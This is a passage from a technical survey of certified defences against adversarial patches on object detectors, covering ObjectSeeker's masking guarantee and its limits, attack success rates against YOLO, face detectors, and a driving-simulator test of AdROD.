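If a line separates the whole patch from enough of the object, masking the patch's side leaves a copy that shows the object without the patch. The attacker can't influence that copy, so the detector's result on it is the same whatever the patch's pattern. The software then merges the boxes from the masked copies with those from the full image. To certify an object, it checks that for every allowed patch position, at least one mask removes the patch and leaves the object detectable. The guarantee then holds for any pattern, including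 one designed to defeat this defense.

The guarantee is limited when a patch sits in the middle of an object. Only part of the object is then visible on either side of any line, so the detector must recognise the object from that part, and its box may be too small. The guarantee covers only hiding attacks, so it doesn't rule out false objects. Wang, Lau and colleagues add that multiple or large patches break the defence.

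Wu and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker with patches made for an undefended YOLO. Clean mAP hardly changed, at 55.7% compared with 56.2%.

| Patch | No defence | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 65.1% |
| Person, rectangular | 68.5% | 52.4% |
| Traffic light, wide | 72.9% | 51.2% |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3% | 91.3% |

The proof covers only objects that pass the certification check, so these attack success rates don't contradict it. They suggest that few objects would pass the check for patches like these. However, Wu and colleagues also count a badly placed box as a successful attack, and a looser guarantee might accept such a box. ObjectSeeker took 97 times as long as the undefended detector.

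### Faces and complete systems

None of the experiments above used a face detector. The robust backbone recipe could probably work for face detectors built on ResNet-50, but MTCNN's three small networks have no ImageNet backbone to replace. ObjectSeeker's method would work less well against a patch on the cheeks or forehead, because removing the patch also removes much of the face.

A guarantee for the detector also gives little assurance about the matcher that follows it, because a face box can keep an IoU above 0.5 and still cut off the chin or change the scale of the crop. Neither proof covers alignment, matching or tracking.

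Wu and colleagues ran the only test of a complete system, in a driving simulator where a car had to stop at a sign with a SysAdv patch. The undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose, and at 40 kilometres per hour it missed over half of them in one lighting condition. With AdROD running all ten detectors on every frame, the car missed no stops at any speed from 20 to 40 kilometres per hour. With AdROD-II, it rarely missed a stop, and only at 40, when it had too few frames to establish a track before the sign disappeared. Wu and colleagues don't report adapting the patch to AdROD for this test.
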